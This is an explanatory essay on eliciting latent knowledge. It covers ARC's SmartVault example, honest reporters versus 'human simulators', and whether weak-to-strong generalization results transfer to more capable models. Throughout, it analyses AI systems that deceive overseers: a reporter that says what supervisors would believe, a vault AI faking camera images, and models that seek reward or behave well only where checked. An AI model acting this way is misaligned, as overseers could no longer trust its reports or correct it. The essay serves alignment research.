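# Why benign generalization in current experiments may not bear on worst-case eliciting latent knowledge

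## Two ways a trained model can answer questions about what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people who train it cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its standard formulation as part of work for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of making AI systems do what their developers intend. The knowledge is called "latent" because the facts are hidden from the person asking, though the system may know them well.

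Researchers have since run many experiments on more modest versions of the problem. They train a model on labels from a supervisor, either a human or a weaker model, who makes mistakes or can label only easy cases. They then test the model on questions the supervisor would get wrong. The results are often encouraging. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) found that large language models trained on a smaller model's labels consistently outperformed the smaller model. When a model trained on imperfect or easy labels answers truthfully on cases the supervisor could not label correctly, this is called benign generalization. Researchers disagree about how much it reveals about far more capable systems, and the disagreement starts from a toy example of ARC's.

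### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has a camera, other sensors, and many doors, arms and other actuators. The owners do not know how to combine the actuators against a clever thief, so they leave that to an AI system. The core of the system is the predictor, a model that takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to forecast their ratings, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted videos rate well.

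The owners' ratings depend only on what the camera shows. A powerful search may find a sequence of actions that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, or that makes the camera show a diamond whatever happens in front of it. The owners would see a diamond and approve. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all the sensors at once, and because the owners would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

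To predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor must represent, somewhere in its computation, whatever keeps the image in place. In this sense it "knows" about the theft. ARC doesn't formally define knowledge, but one of its informal criteria is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and the model predicts better because of that feature. A model can have such knowledge without any data that humans lack. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser-ranging data to a human operator. Only the drone's software can make out the shapes of objects from that data.

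The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Because nobody could reliably label sophisticated thefts, engineers train the reporter on easy cases that people can label. In these cases, a weak AI operates the vault, its plans are simple enough for people to follow, and any tampering it attempts is obvious. The engineers then hope that the reporter will keep answering correctly when the plans become too complex for people to understand. ARC's report treats this hope as plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out the situation and the most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

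### Direct translator and human simulator

To show how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Given the observed values of some variables, the net determines probabilities for the others.

The example has two such nets, one for the predictor and one for the human labeller. The predictor's net may be enormous, and its variables may be anything from the presence of the diamond to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the first part of the video, *v*₁, and the action sequence, *a*. It then infers the probable state of its remaining variables, *z*, and uses them to predict the second part of the video, *v*₂. The labeller's net has different variables, *h*, such as "where the diamond is"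 and "whether someone tampered with the camera". The labeller observes *v*₁, *a* and *v*₂, infers the probable state of *h*, and answers from the variables the question concerns.

A reporter can fill in the human's variables in two ways. The direct translator fills in what the human should believe. It starts from *z*, the predictor's own representation of the situation, and converts it using some translating function *f*, so that *h* = *f*(*z*). Suppose the predictor has no variable for the diamond's location but records what occupies each point in space. The translator then goes through the points, finds the one that holds the diamond, and checks whether it lies inside the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The human simulator fills in what the human would believe after seeing the same evidence. It ignores nearly all of *z* and runs the human's own inference on only the actions and the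 video, including the predicted part, computing P<sub>human</sub>(*h* | *v*₁, *a*, *v*₂).

Four cases show where the two ways of answering agree, assuming the predictor is right about each one. In every case, the question is whether the diamond is in the vault.

| Case | Truth | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
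| Training: a clumsy theft in full view | No | No | No | No |
| Training: a theft the labeller misses | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deployment: a sophisticated theft, picture unchanged | No | Yes | No | Yes |

On every correctly labelled training case, the human's belief matches the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and receive the same loss, the error score that training reduces. They give different answers on the sophisticated theft, which is a disagreement case: a question on which the truth and the supervisor's belief differ. If training has produced the human simulator, the owners still have their original problem, that the search can score better by fooling them.

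The mislabelled theft in the third row favours the human simulator, which matches the label, over the direct translator, which is penalized for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues set such errors aside because they see many plausible ways to reduce them, think the direct translator is hard to obtain even from clean labels, and expect that a method that obtained it robustly would tolerate a few mistakes. Experimenters who train on faulty labels keep these errors in. In that one respect their setting is harsher than ARC's, because a model that moves towards the truth does so against some of its training signal.

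When several solutions fit the data equally well, the choice between them depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to pick one over the others. ARC relies on this bias when it disregards silly reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". It expects realistic regularization (a penalty or limit that steers training away from contrived solutions) to rule them out. ARC found no comparable assurance against the human simulator, and Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no feedback on behaviour alone can rule it out with certainty. The distinction is still used beyond the toy example. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to train language models under varying qualities of oversight, frames the problem as direct translator against human simulator.

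### What the worst case demands

ARC asks for a training method that yields honest answers no matter how training shapes the predictor. Its researchers look for one through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case, a way the predictor and the humans might each model the world. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker responds with a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can then argue that the scenario is incoherent or that training would find the good reporter. The breaker needs a new test case if that argument holds, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

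Training on easy questions does not rule out the human simulator, but the builder can respond with better labels. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive the onlookers, and then supplies the answers, knowing what was done. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an onlooker checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the onlooker now gets the case wrong, and training penalises it. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough human, one who checks all hundred. This reporter fits every label but still fails when the vault's AI exploits an effect in transistors that is not in the human net.

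The builder then uses AI assistants to extend human understanding. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the stepwise adjustment of a network's parameters, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than anything resembling science. This matters because ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the predictor. As a last resort, people might adopt whichever net predicts best, but that net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". This is an ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts the predictor uses to model the world and those humans use. In the textbook case, the predictor models the world as atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's working parts correspond to no concept a person would recognise.

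In each of these rounds, "human simulator" refers to a better-informed human, starting with a casual onlooker and ending with the best-informed person the training budget could produce. An experimenter testing for imitation therefore has to specify whose beliefs the model might be imitating.

The breaker cannot win with just any wrong answer. A counterexample must meet three conditions:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict what people would say about all sorts of hypothetical cases, which fixes the meaning of the words.
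- The answer is plainly wrong, on a concrete matter that a human could easily grasp. A quick swap of the diamond for a fake qualifies. Replacing its atoms one by one with new carbon over many years does not, since people could argue about whether that is theft.
- The model knows better. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

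The human simulator meets all three conditions in the sophisticated theft case. Restricting attention to clear failures also limits what the builder must achieve, since a reporter has to indicate that the diamond is gone but doesn't have to explain novel physics or settle borderline cases.

A counterexample does not have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues grant that no real network will consist of tidy inference in a Bayes net, but they hold that a strategy should work even if one did. They give two main reasons. A method that works on human-level systems might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to devise another. Researchers can also examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Because the standard is so strict, failing it does not show that a strategy would fail in practice. ARC's report leaves open the possibility, which many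 optimists hope for, that training on easy questions will simply work in practice and that ontology mismatch will never cause trouble. In 2021, Christiano gave roughly even odds that a worst-case solution exists.

### The argument about present experiments

Benign generalization in an experiment is evidence about inductive bias, because training landed nearer to the honest solution than to the others open to it. A common explanation is salience, or how easily training can find and use a feature that the model already represents. According to EleutherAI, a research group that has run experiments of this type, Burns and colleagues interpret their own results to mean that some tasks are salient to the model before it is trained on the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues suggest roughly measuring salience by whether a simple linear classifier can read the right answer off the model's internal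 activations.

If salience is the explanation, it matters why the truth was salient and whether the supervisor's view was salient too. Christiano had raised this worry before the ARC report, in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). He proposed training a language model to answer some kinds of questions about French sentences and testing it on other kinds. He expected "tell humans what they want to hear" to become a severe problem eventually, but not in systems like GPT-3. His largest concern about the experiment was that honest answers about French are very close to text the model has already seen, while convincing nonsense about French is not. This would favour honesty in the test, but not on subjects that no human understands. In the comments, he judged this effect of pretraining fairly likely to be enough for GPT-3, but was much more sceptical about other domains.

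Burns and colleagues list two forms of the same difficulty among the limits of their work. The first, "pretraining leakage", is that the training text already contained human answers to many of the test tasks, at least indirectly, which may have made the right answers artificially easy to elicit. The second, "imitation saliency", is that future models will probably already represent how humans think and err, while the models in the experiment had never learned to imitate a small language model. Either could make generalization look better in the experiment than it will be in later models. These remarks concern GPT-3 and the GPT-4 family, and evidence is needed to tell whether they also apply to the models of 2026.

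1. In current models the truth about the questions that experimenters ask is salient. Human text is full of correct answers to such questions, so training finds a suitable feature ready to use.
2. An accurate model of the supervisor is costly for current models to build, or they lack one altogether, so the supervisor's particular mistakes are hard to copy.
3. Greater capability may reverse both conditions. A more capable model may predict its supervisors cheaply, while its own knowledge takes forms that no human text describes and that are laborious to translate.
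4. Benign generalization in present experiments therefore need not transfer to more capable models, let alone to the worst case.

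## What a favourable experiment can and cannot show about the worst case

Suppose researchers train a hundred models on imperfect labels, and all hundred answer truthfully where their supervisors would have gone wrong. There are two reasons to doubt that this result tells us much about the worst case. First, a worst-case claim covers every predictor that training could produce, so no number of successes can prove it, though one failure would refute it. Second, people who expect trouble in later models may have expected these successes too. If so, the successes do little to show who is right.

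The logical reason is beyond dispute and would still hold after a million successful experiments, but it matters only to someone who wants a guarantee, as ARC does. Most people who cite benign generalization want to know how the next few generations of models will probably behave, so only the evidential reason is relevant to them.

### Why good outcomes cannot prove a guarantee

Friedl and colleagues state the logical reason precisely using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decisions and for utilities, which score the result. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes the variable before deciding, and an arrow from a variable to a utility means that the score depends on it. In their simplest example, an AI system reads a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Nobody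 has measured the sunshine, but the system may be able to infer it because it affects the measurements in the report. The diagram cannot have an arrow from the sunshine to the training score, however, because the developers cannot reward an answer for matching a fact they do not observe.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are 99 percent accurate will sometimes be honest but wrong. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the best possible score under every change in its circumstances. Suppose a weather system's wind gauge jams at zero, the system learns of this, and its score depends on the real wind. A robustly capable system would work out the wind from its other measurements instead of repeating the reading. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide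 for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Under these conditions, developers who reward true answers also reward honest ones, at least on questions they can check.

The difficulty lies in questions the evaluator cannot check. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. After training, it is given adversarial code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. Even if every training label was right, a policy of reporting whether the code is correct and a policy of reporting what the engineer would conclude both fit the labels perfectly. The diagram includes the evaluator as a separate variable, and the agent scores a point when its answer matches the evaluator's verdict. An agent that always gives the evaluator's verdict is an evaluation simulator, which is a more general form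 of the human simulator because the evaluator need not be a person.

By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluators make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the verdict, given what it can observe, differs from its best guess about the truth. The score is highest when the answer matches the verdict, so an agent that always maximizes the score gives its best guess about the verdict, even where it believes something else. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because if the agent cannot foresee them, its best guess about the verdict may still be its best guess about the truth. The theorem also has some technical conditions, including that the answer does not alter anything else the score depends on.

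The theorem is consistent with the experiments, in which students trained on a weaker model's labels became more accurate than that model, because it applies only to agents that achieve the best possible score. The weaker model's mistakes are a fixed function of the text it reads, so a student reading the same text could in principle learn all of them. Copying those mistakes would match the labels better, so a student that ends up more accurate than the weaker model has not achieved the best possible score. This kind of benign generalization therefore depends on training falling short of a perfect fit, and the theorem does not guarantee that more capable students will continue to fall short.

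Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof compares two scoring rules, one that rewards the truth and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both rules reward the same answers on the training cases, so an agent built for either one is optimal there. They reward different answers on any case the evaluator would get wrong.

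Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result for training on behaviour alone depends mainly on its indifference condition. They call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", training may output either one. If training might output any agent with a perfect training score, and the evaluation simulator has such a score, the result follows almost immediately, but it gives no probability for the bad outcome.

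Real training is probably not indifferent between solutions, since inductive bias favours some over others. Researchers who train a model on easy questions and find honest answers on hard ones have measured how far training departs from indifference for one type of model, one kind of question and one training procedure. A favourable experiment can show no more than this directly, but the result is useful because developers who have repeatedly seen which reporter their method produces know more than the theorem assumes. To extend the finding to models unlike those they tested, they need to explain why training favoured the honest reporter. Friedl and colleagues call for experiments on how honest behaviour generalizes from easy questions to hard ones, but they don't offer a solution to ELK.

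The proofs also assume that there is no ontology mismatch. The agent and the developers share one set of variables, and every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Friedl and colleagues point out that without this assumption an honest answer is hard even to define, since a question might concern a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model of the world. The theorems therefore show that the simulator remains possible even when translation is trivial. The argument against transfer has a separate premise, that translation becomes more laborious as models improve, which the theorems do not address.

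### How much a good result should change anyone's mind

The evidential reason is easiest to see with numbers, all of them invented here for illustration. Take two hypotheses. Under "always benign", training on easy or imperfect labels produces honest answers at every level of capability. Under "benign now, bad later", it does so in today's models but not in much stronger ones. Suppose a favourable result today has a probability of 0.95 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second. Someone who starts with even odds and sees a favourable result should then believe "always benign" with probability

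0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54.

The result moved them from 50 percent to about 54. An unfavourable result, with a probability of 0.05 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second, would have moved them from 50 percent to 20. This type of experiment can lower confidence in the optimistic view much more than it can raise it.

Repeating the experiment helps only if the repetitions are independent. With ten independent successes, the ratio of 0.95 to 0.8 would be raised to the tenth power, and the probability of "always benign" would rise to about 85 percent. But if human answers in the training text made the truth easy to find in one experiment, they probably did the same in the others, and ten successes may provide little more evidence than one.

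But comparing only these two hypotheses leaves out people who thought generalization might fail even in today's models. If we add this third hypothesis and give each a prior of one third, we get the following figures, which are again invented.

| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of a favourable result | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always benign | 33% | 0.95 | 49% |
| Benign now, bad later | 33% | 0.8 | 41% |
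| Bad already | 33% | 0.2 | 10% |

A favourable result now raises the probability of the optimist's view much more. Nearly all of that increase comes from "bad already" becoming less probable, while "benign now, bad later" becomes more probable too.

Christiano's 2021 forecasts roughly follow this pattern. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he did not expect systems like GPT-3 to tell people what they want to hear, but he gave only about a 50 percent chance of a strong positive result on his proposed translation task, because generalization could fail for many more ordinary reasons. If existing systems did generalize well, he wrote, he would move towards thinking that telling people what they want to hear was the main reason for pessimism. In the table's terms, he would lower "bad already" and raise the other two.

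He also thought that pessimists should eventually become less pessimistic if models generalized honestly to kinds of knowledge left out of their training. On his view, favourable results are therefore weak evidence, and someone who accepts his argument cannot dismiss them all as irrelevant.

Some optimists might concede that present models fail to generalize from a few categories of question and still expect future models to succeed because they will be smarter. Christiano was relatively sceptical of this, because the tests he had in mind used subjects the model already understood, so a failure would mean the model wasn't reporting what it knew. Similarly, pessimists who set aside today's successes because they expect a reversal should be able to say what would cause it and at roughly what level of capability.

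How much a favourable result counts also depends on how capable the model is. The 0.8 in the example describes a pessimist who doesn't expect trouble yet. As models become more capable, that pessimist must consider trouble more likely in each new test. If the probability of a favourable result under "benign now, bad later" fell to 0.4, the same success would move an undecided observer from 50 percent to 70 percent. Christiano expected simple forms of telling people what they want to hear to appear much earlier than deliberate deception, because they require no long-term planning. If he is right, experimenters have a fair chance of catching the reversal as it begins, and its absence in successive generations of models would add up to real evidence against it.

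### The case for transfer

Most of the trends researchers have measured favour the optimists. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, the opposite of what one would expect if imitation were already becoming easier. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct and that these estimates improve with scale. This suggests that larger models have more knowledge about their own reliability for training to use. It does not establish that training would use that knowledge on questions humans cannot check, since the researchers needed known answers to score the estimates.

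No one has clearly demonstrated a reversal in which the smaller models in a family generalize honestly from imperfect labels while the larger ones, trained in the same way, imitate the supervisor. A prediction of future failure becomes less credible the longer it goes without an example. But the lack of an example would be stronger evidence against this one if experimenters had often created the conditions under which the reversal should occur, with a supervisor that is easy to imitate and a truth that is hard to translate.

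Evidence from a related area is less reassuring. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano argues that penalizing bad behaviour in training may lead models to keep seeking reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. He thinks the last few years of evidence have only made this failure look more likely. It resembles evaluation simulation, because the model learns to satisfy whatever checks its work. But his examples are agents that take unintended actions to complete tasks, or to appear to complete them, rather than reporters trained to answer factual questions. A model might cheat on a task and still answer honestly when asked about it, so these examples make the reversal more plausible but do not show it happening.

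Two different hopes can rest on present results. Christiano and colleagues find that people who are optimistic about alignment in practice seem to hold one of two views:

- ELK will turn out to be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent systems. Training on questions that people can answer with confidence will be enough, or researchers will find another practical method, such as reading a model's knowledge from its internal workings.
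- ELK will become a problem for superintelligent systems, but people can avoid it for long enough by training only weaker ones. Developers would break tasks into pieces that humans understand, and the resulting systems would then help to reach a more stable position, perhaps by solving alignment themselves.

Favourable experiments on today's models support a plan to stop at weaker systems much better than they support the claim that ELK is easy. The plan requires honesty to transfer only up to the point where AI can give substantial help with alignment, while the claim requires it to transfer without limit. The experiments cover only a small part of that unlimited range, but a larger share of the range the plan requires.

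Under the limited plan, users need an honest answer about whether an assistant's proposed solution to alignment works, but they may be unable to check that answer. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI systems may remain optimized for short-term performance, and that people may struggle to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to trust them. Current experiments would support the plan more directly if they tested honesty about research that the supervisors could not evaluate.

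### Why ARC aims at the worst case, and whether the aim is feasible

ARC's main reply to the optimists is that a method that works today could fail too abruptly for anyone to replace it. Christiano and colleagues also think theoretical work would help even if nobody finds a worst-case solution. A researcher who has worked out on paper how a strategy would break knows what to measure in experiments and has alternatives ready if honest generalization starts to fail.

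In describing its theoretical research, ARC acknowledges that its worst-case approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. Benign generalization could be an example of such structure. If training on human text reliably makes the truth the easiest thing for a reporter to use, a method that relied on this could work on every system anyone ever builds and still fail against a breaker who imagines a predictor without that property.

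It is less clear now than it seemed in 2021 whether anyone can achieve the guarantee. That year, Christiano gave even odds that a worst-case solution exists and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. ARC went on to look for explanations of how networks produce their outputs, and Christiano applied this approach to the diamond in the vault in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). The hope is that someone who understands why a model normally does well could notice when a good result on a particular input comes about in some other way. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the idea is mostly set aside for now.

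ARC now concentrates on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights. Its rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, which is almost the reverse of learning from experiments. The researcher illustrates this with an example in which each number below 2³⁰ has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 550 with +1 and 450 with −1. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 100/1,000, or 0.1. ARC's kind of estimator starts with a presumed average of zero and treats the values as unrelated to one another. Each checked number therefore changes the estimate only by its share of the total, and the result is 100/2³⁰, or about 0.0000001.

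Under this rule, a thousand honest answers from a model are almost no evidence about its unchecked answers unless someone can explain what connects the two. The rule would be needlessly strict for rainfall or the kinds of question that users ask, and ARC is willing to learn about these from samples. ARC treats a model's weights differently because gradient descent has heavily optimized them to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. This goes further than the evidential argument about salience, which gives a reason to doubt that results will carry over to stronger models. ARC's rule is designed for a model that may behave well only on the cases people check.

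Even so, ARC does not expect its tools to work on every possible network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals anything beyond what the program does. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. Its guarantee would cover networks whose training it had followed.

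Work towards the guarantee is at an early stage. In a discussion below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but that finding them is less likely than not to be tractable. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. His earlier even odds concerned a different question, whether a solution exists at all. Others are more doubtful. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* was written by a theoretical researcher who worked at ARC for a little more than a year and became sceptical of the programme.

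In the same post, Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He means that developers could no longer use these methods to get competitive work from a system without it taking over. He thinks it fairly likely that the methods can scale in principle, although developers may still apply them badly. The estimate covers monitoring and other safeguards as well as honest generalization, so it is not a forecast about ELK alone. It shows that someone can devote himself to the worst case while thinking it probably won't arise.

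Christiano works on a plan with a 10 percent chance of success because the alternatives could all fail together. Most efforts to shape generalization assume that developers can change how a model generalizes by adjusting some feature of its training, without making the model much less useful. If very capable models instead come to pursue whatever training rewards, however developers set up the details, none of those efforts will work. Christiano thinks ARC's methods would probably still work.

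## How the costs of honesty and of imitation change with capability

The prediction that more capable models will imitate their supervisors assumes that training tends towards reporters that take less information to specify or less computation to run. It also assumes that, as models become more capable, translation will take more information or computation and imitation will take less.

Engineers can strengthen the preference for cheap solutions. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a penalty to the training objective, so that training minimizes

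question-answering loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the labels contain no errors, the reporter with the smaller penalty has the lower total for any positive λ.

### Complexity

A penalty on complexity seems at first to favour honesty. The simulator has to contain a complete model of a human, including people's concepts, how those concepts depend on one another, and how people draw conclusions from a video. The translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's representation. It doesn't have to specify how thieves, cameras and diamonds affect one another, because the predictor already models this.

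The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The human model stays the same size, so the simulator's complexity hardly changes, while the translator's has no obvious upper limit. If the question is how many people are in a room and the predictor represents solid objects, the translator needs a rule for which objects are people. If the predictor represents molecules, the translator also needs a rule for finding objects among them, and atoms or fields would require further rules. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic and that the progression could not continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They expect other differences in abstraction to have a similar effect, and in 2021 they already thought it plausible that translation was complex for existing deep learning models.

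They work out a more exact case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The predictor models individual cells. The imaginary people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid and think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally.

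To report whether an object is at a certain place, the translator must store the object's pattern of cells and compare it with the predictor's grid. The simulator needs the people's own rules, such as "this object moves diagonally at speed 1". If the objects had a million cells, the stored pattern and the time needed to check it would grow in proportion. The rules of motion and the work of applying them would grow much less, provided that people's observations became coarser as the objects grew. Beyond some size, the simulator would be both shorter and faster than the translator. The proportional growth depends on the patterns having no regularities that would allow a shorter description, so the example shows that a reversal is possible but not how common it would be.

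### Computation time

The simulator has to run a person's whole chain of inference to answer even one question, while the translator can apparently look up the answer. A penalty on computation time might therefore favour the translator. The translator could lose this advantage too if the predictor is large enough. With 10¹³ variables, answering almost any question might require examining a great many of them, and even a trivial operation on each would add up to a lot of computation.

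A better defence of the translator against this argument is that, although the size of the human model is fixed, the work of drawing inferences from it is not. A simulator that must match a trusted operator's labels has to search the video for every trick the operator might have used, which can take very long. The predictor has already done a comparable search in its own terms to forecast the video. The translator can reuse the result, while the simulator has to start again from the video. As predictors get better at difficult inferences, this saving may grow along with the computation that translation requires.

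Christiano and colleagues reply that the training questions may be too easy for the time saved to matter. Some inference problems are certainly hard, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but both reporters could fail at a problem like that, so it would favour neither. A training set that favours honesty needs questions that are hard to answer from the video and easy to answer from the predictor's state, but still correctly labelled. Reusing the predictor's inference must also save more time than any other shortcut available to the simulator. ARC could not rule out such a training set and thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones. Such a training set would help even if the fastest reporter were only partly honest, because researchers might be able to extract the translation it used internally.

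One variant penalizes the reporter for the predictor's computation as well as its own. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that it happens. The simulator needs the predictor to work out the rest of the video too, because its answer depends on whether anyone will see the rip. The breaker then changes the order of events. A careful thief first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody could notice. Once the camera is altered, the owners' future belief is settled but the theft is still uncertain, so a reporter can save time by giving the owners' belief as its answer.

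### Borrowing the predictor's model of people

A predictor that forecasts what people do or write must already model people. A reporter that simulates a human may be able to read out that model instead of supplying its own, which the discussion so far has assumed it must do. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* says that imitation is especially natural for a model to learn on tasks that require predicting humans.

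Christiano's *A problem and three ideas*, a post that predates ARC's report, explains why a reporter can imitate people with little extra machinery. To forecast what people will say, the predictor must already connect its model of the world to human language. An imitating reporter can reuse the part that predicts people, whereas an honest reporter needs machinery that makes a similar connection a second time. Christiano proposed changing the training objective so that the honest machinery would offset its own added length by shortening the description of the human model. He expected this to remove, at most, the bias towards imitation, leaving several possible models with similar scores.

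ARC's report gives little attention to reporters that borrow the predictor's model of humans. If engineers prevented this borrowing, the reporter could still build its own human model, which might be simpler than translating. The simulator built from scratch is therefore the harder case for someone seeking a guarantee. Borrowing may matter more for forecasting the next few generations of models, because it requires the predictor to model people well but doesn't require the predictor's own concepts to be alien.

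When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ELK proposals, some entrants tried to detect imitation by penalizing any reporter that engineers could easily convert into a general predictor of human behaviour. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a human simulator scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can convert it into anything else. Scrambling makes the simulator longer and slower, but if honest translation requires enough code and computation, the scrambled simulator still requires less.

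### The four combinations in numbers

The two changes are easiest to compare as description lengths, the number of bits needed to specify a reporter to someone who already has the predictor. The figures below are invented. Translation takes 300 bits for a simple predictor and 2,000 for an alien one. Simulation takes 1,000 bits if the reporter must build a model of a human from scratch, and 150 if it can read one out of the predictor.

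| Predictor's concepts | Human model | Translator | Simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to translate | Built from scratch | 300 | 1,000 | Translator, by 700 bits |
| Simple to translate | Read out | 300 | 150 | Simulator, by 150 bits |
| Alien | Built from scratch | 2,000 | 1,000 | Simulator, by 1,000 bits |
| Alien | Read out | 2,000 | 150 | Simulator, by 1,850 bits |

The translator is shorter only when the predictor is simple to translate and contains no human model that a reporter could reuse. If either condition fails, the translator is longer. If training favoured reporters in proportion to 2<sup>−L</sup>, where *L* is the length in bits, each bit saved would double a reporter's weight. A ten-bit saving would give odds of about a thousand to one, so even the smallest difference in the table would be decisive.

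The table favors the simulator by letting only it read out something ready-made. A predictor trained on human text has also learned to put much of what it represents into words, since many of the writers it predicts are well informed. If a reporter could read out the truth for 100 bits, the translator would be shorter in all four rows. The salience explanation of present results amounts to saying that such a short readout exists for the questions experimenters ask. It would not exist for facts that no writer has ever described, but the simulator could still use a ready-made model of the supervisor.

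### What label errors add

Errors in the labels can favour imitation even in the first row. Suppose all the questions have yes-or-no answers, and each reporter gives 99 percent probability to the answer it computes and 1 percent to the other. A label to which a reporter gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so an expected label costs about 0.01 bits and an unexpected one about 6.64. When the supervisor makes a systematic error, the simulator computes the same wrong answer and pays 0.01 bits, while the translator pays 6.64. The difference is

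log₂(0.99 / 0.01) = log₂ 99 ≈ 6.63 bits per error.

The translator starts with a lead of 700 bits over the simulator. The first 105 errors reduce that lead by about 696 bits, and the 106th puts the simulator ahead. Random errors don't count towards the 106, because they penalize both reporters equally.

A total of 106 errors is 1 percent of 10,600 labels but only about 0.01 percent of a million. If the supervisor's rate of systematic error stays constant, collecting more labels will eventually favour the simulator, because the errors accumulate while the translator's 700-bit lead does not grow. This takes longer if both reporters assign a higher probability to a wrong label. At 10 percent, each error would reduce the translator's lead by log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and 221 errors would cancel it.

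The calculation leaves out hybrids, which answer honestly except where they copy a particular human error. Suppose the supervisor's only systematic error is to miss thefts at night. A translator with a special exception for night-time thefts might match every label with 350 bits, far fewer than the simulator's 1,000. A full human model is shorter only when the errors are varied enough to need many separate exceptions. An experiment in which a model copies one simple error therefore doesn't show that the model is a human simulator.

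Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the number of errors:

- Supervisors can penalize an answer only when they are confident that a proposed alternative is better.
- An AI critic can point out reasons to doubt a label before the supervisor commits to it.
- Engineers can look for the few examples that most influence the reporter's answers on disagreement cases, then discard them or have people label them again with more care.
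- Engineers can train on fewer labels. If 10,000 are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would probably leave no errors at all.

A reporter that shares parameters with the predictor may learn from fewer labels, but sharing also makes it easier for the reporter to reuse the predictor's model of a human. ARC therefore warns against reducing the need for labels this way. It expects that an honest reporter may need a lot of data, because the hardest cases are those in which the honest reporter is complex compared with the predictor.

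### Why varied answers are not enough

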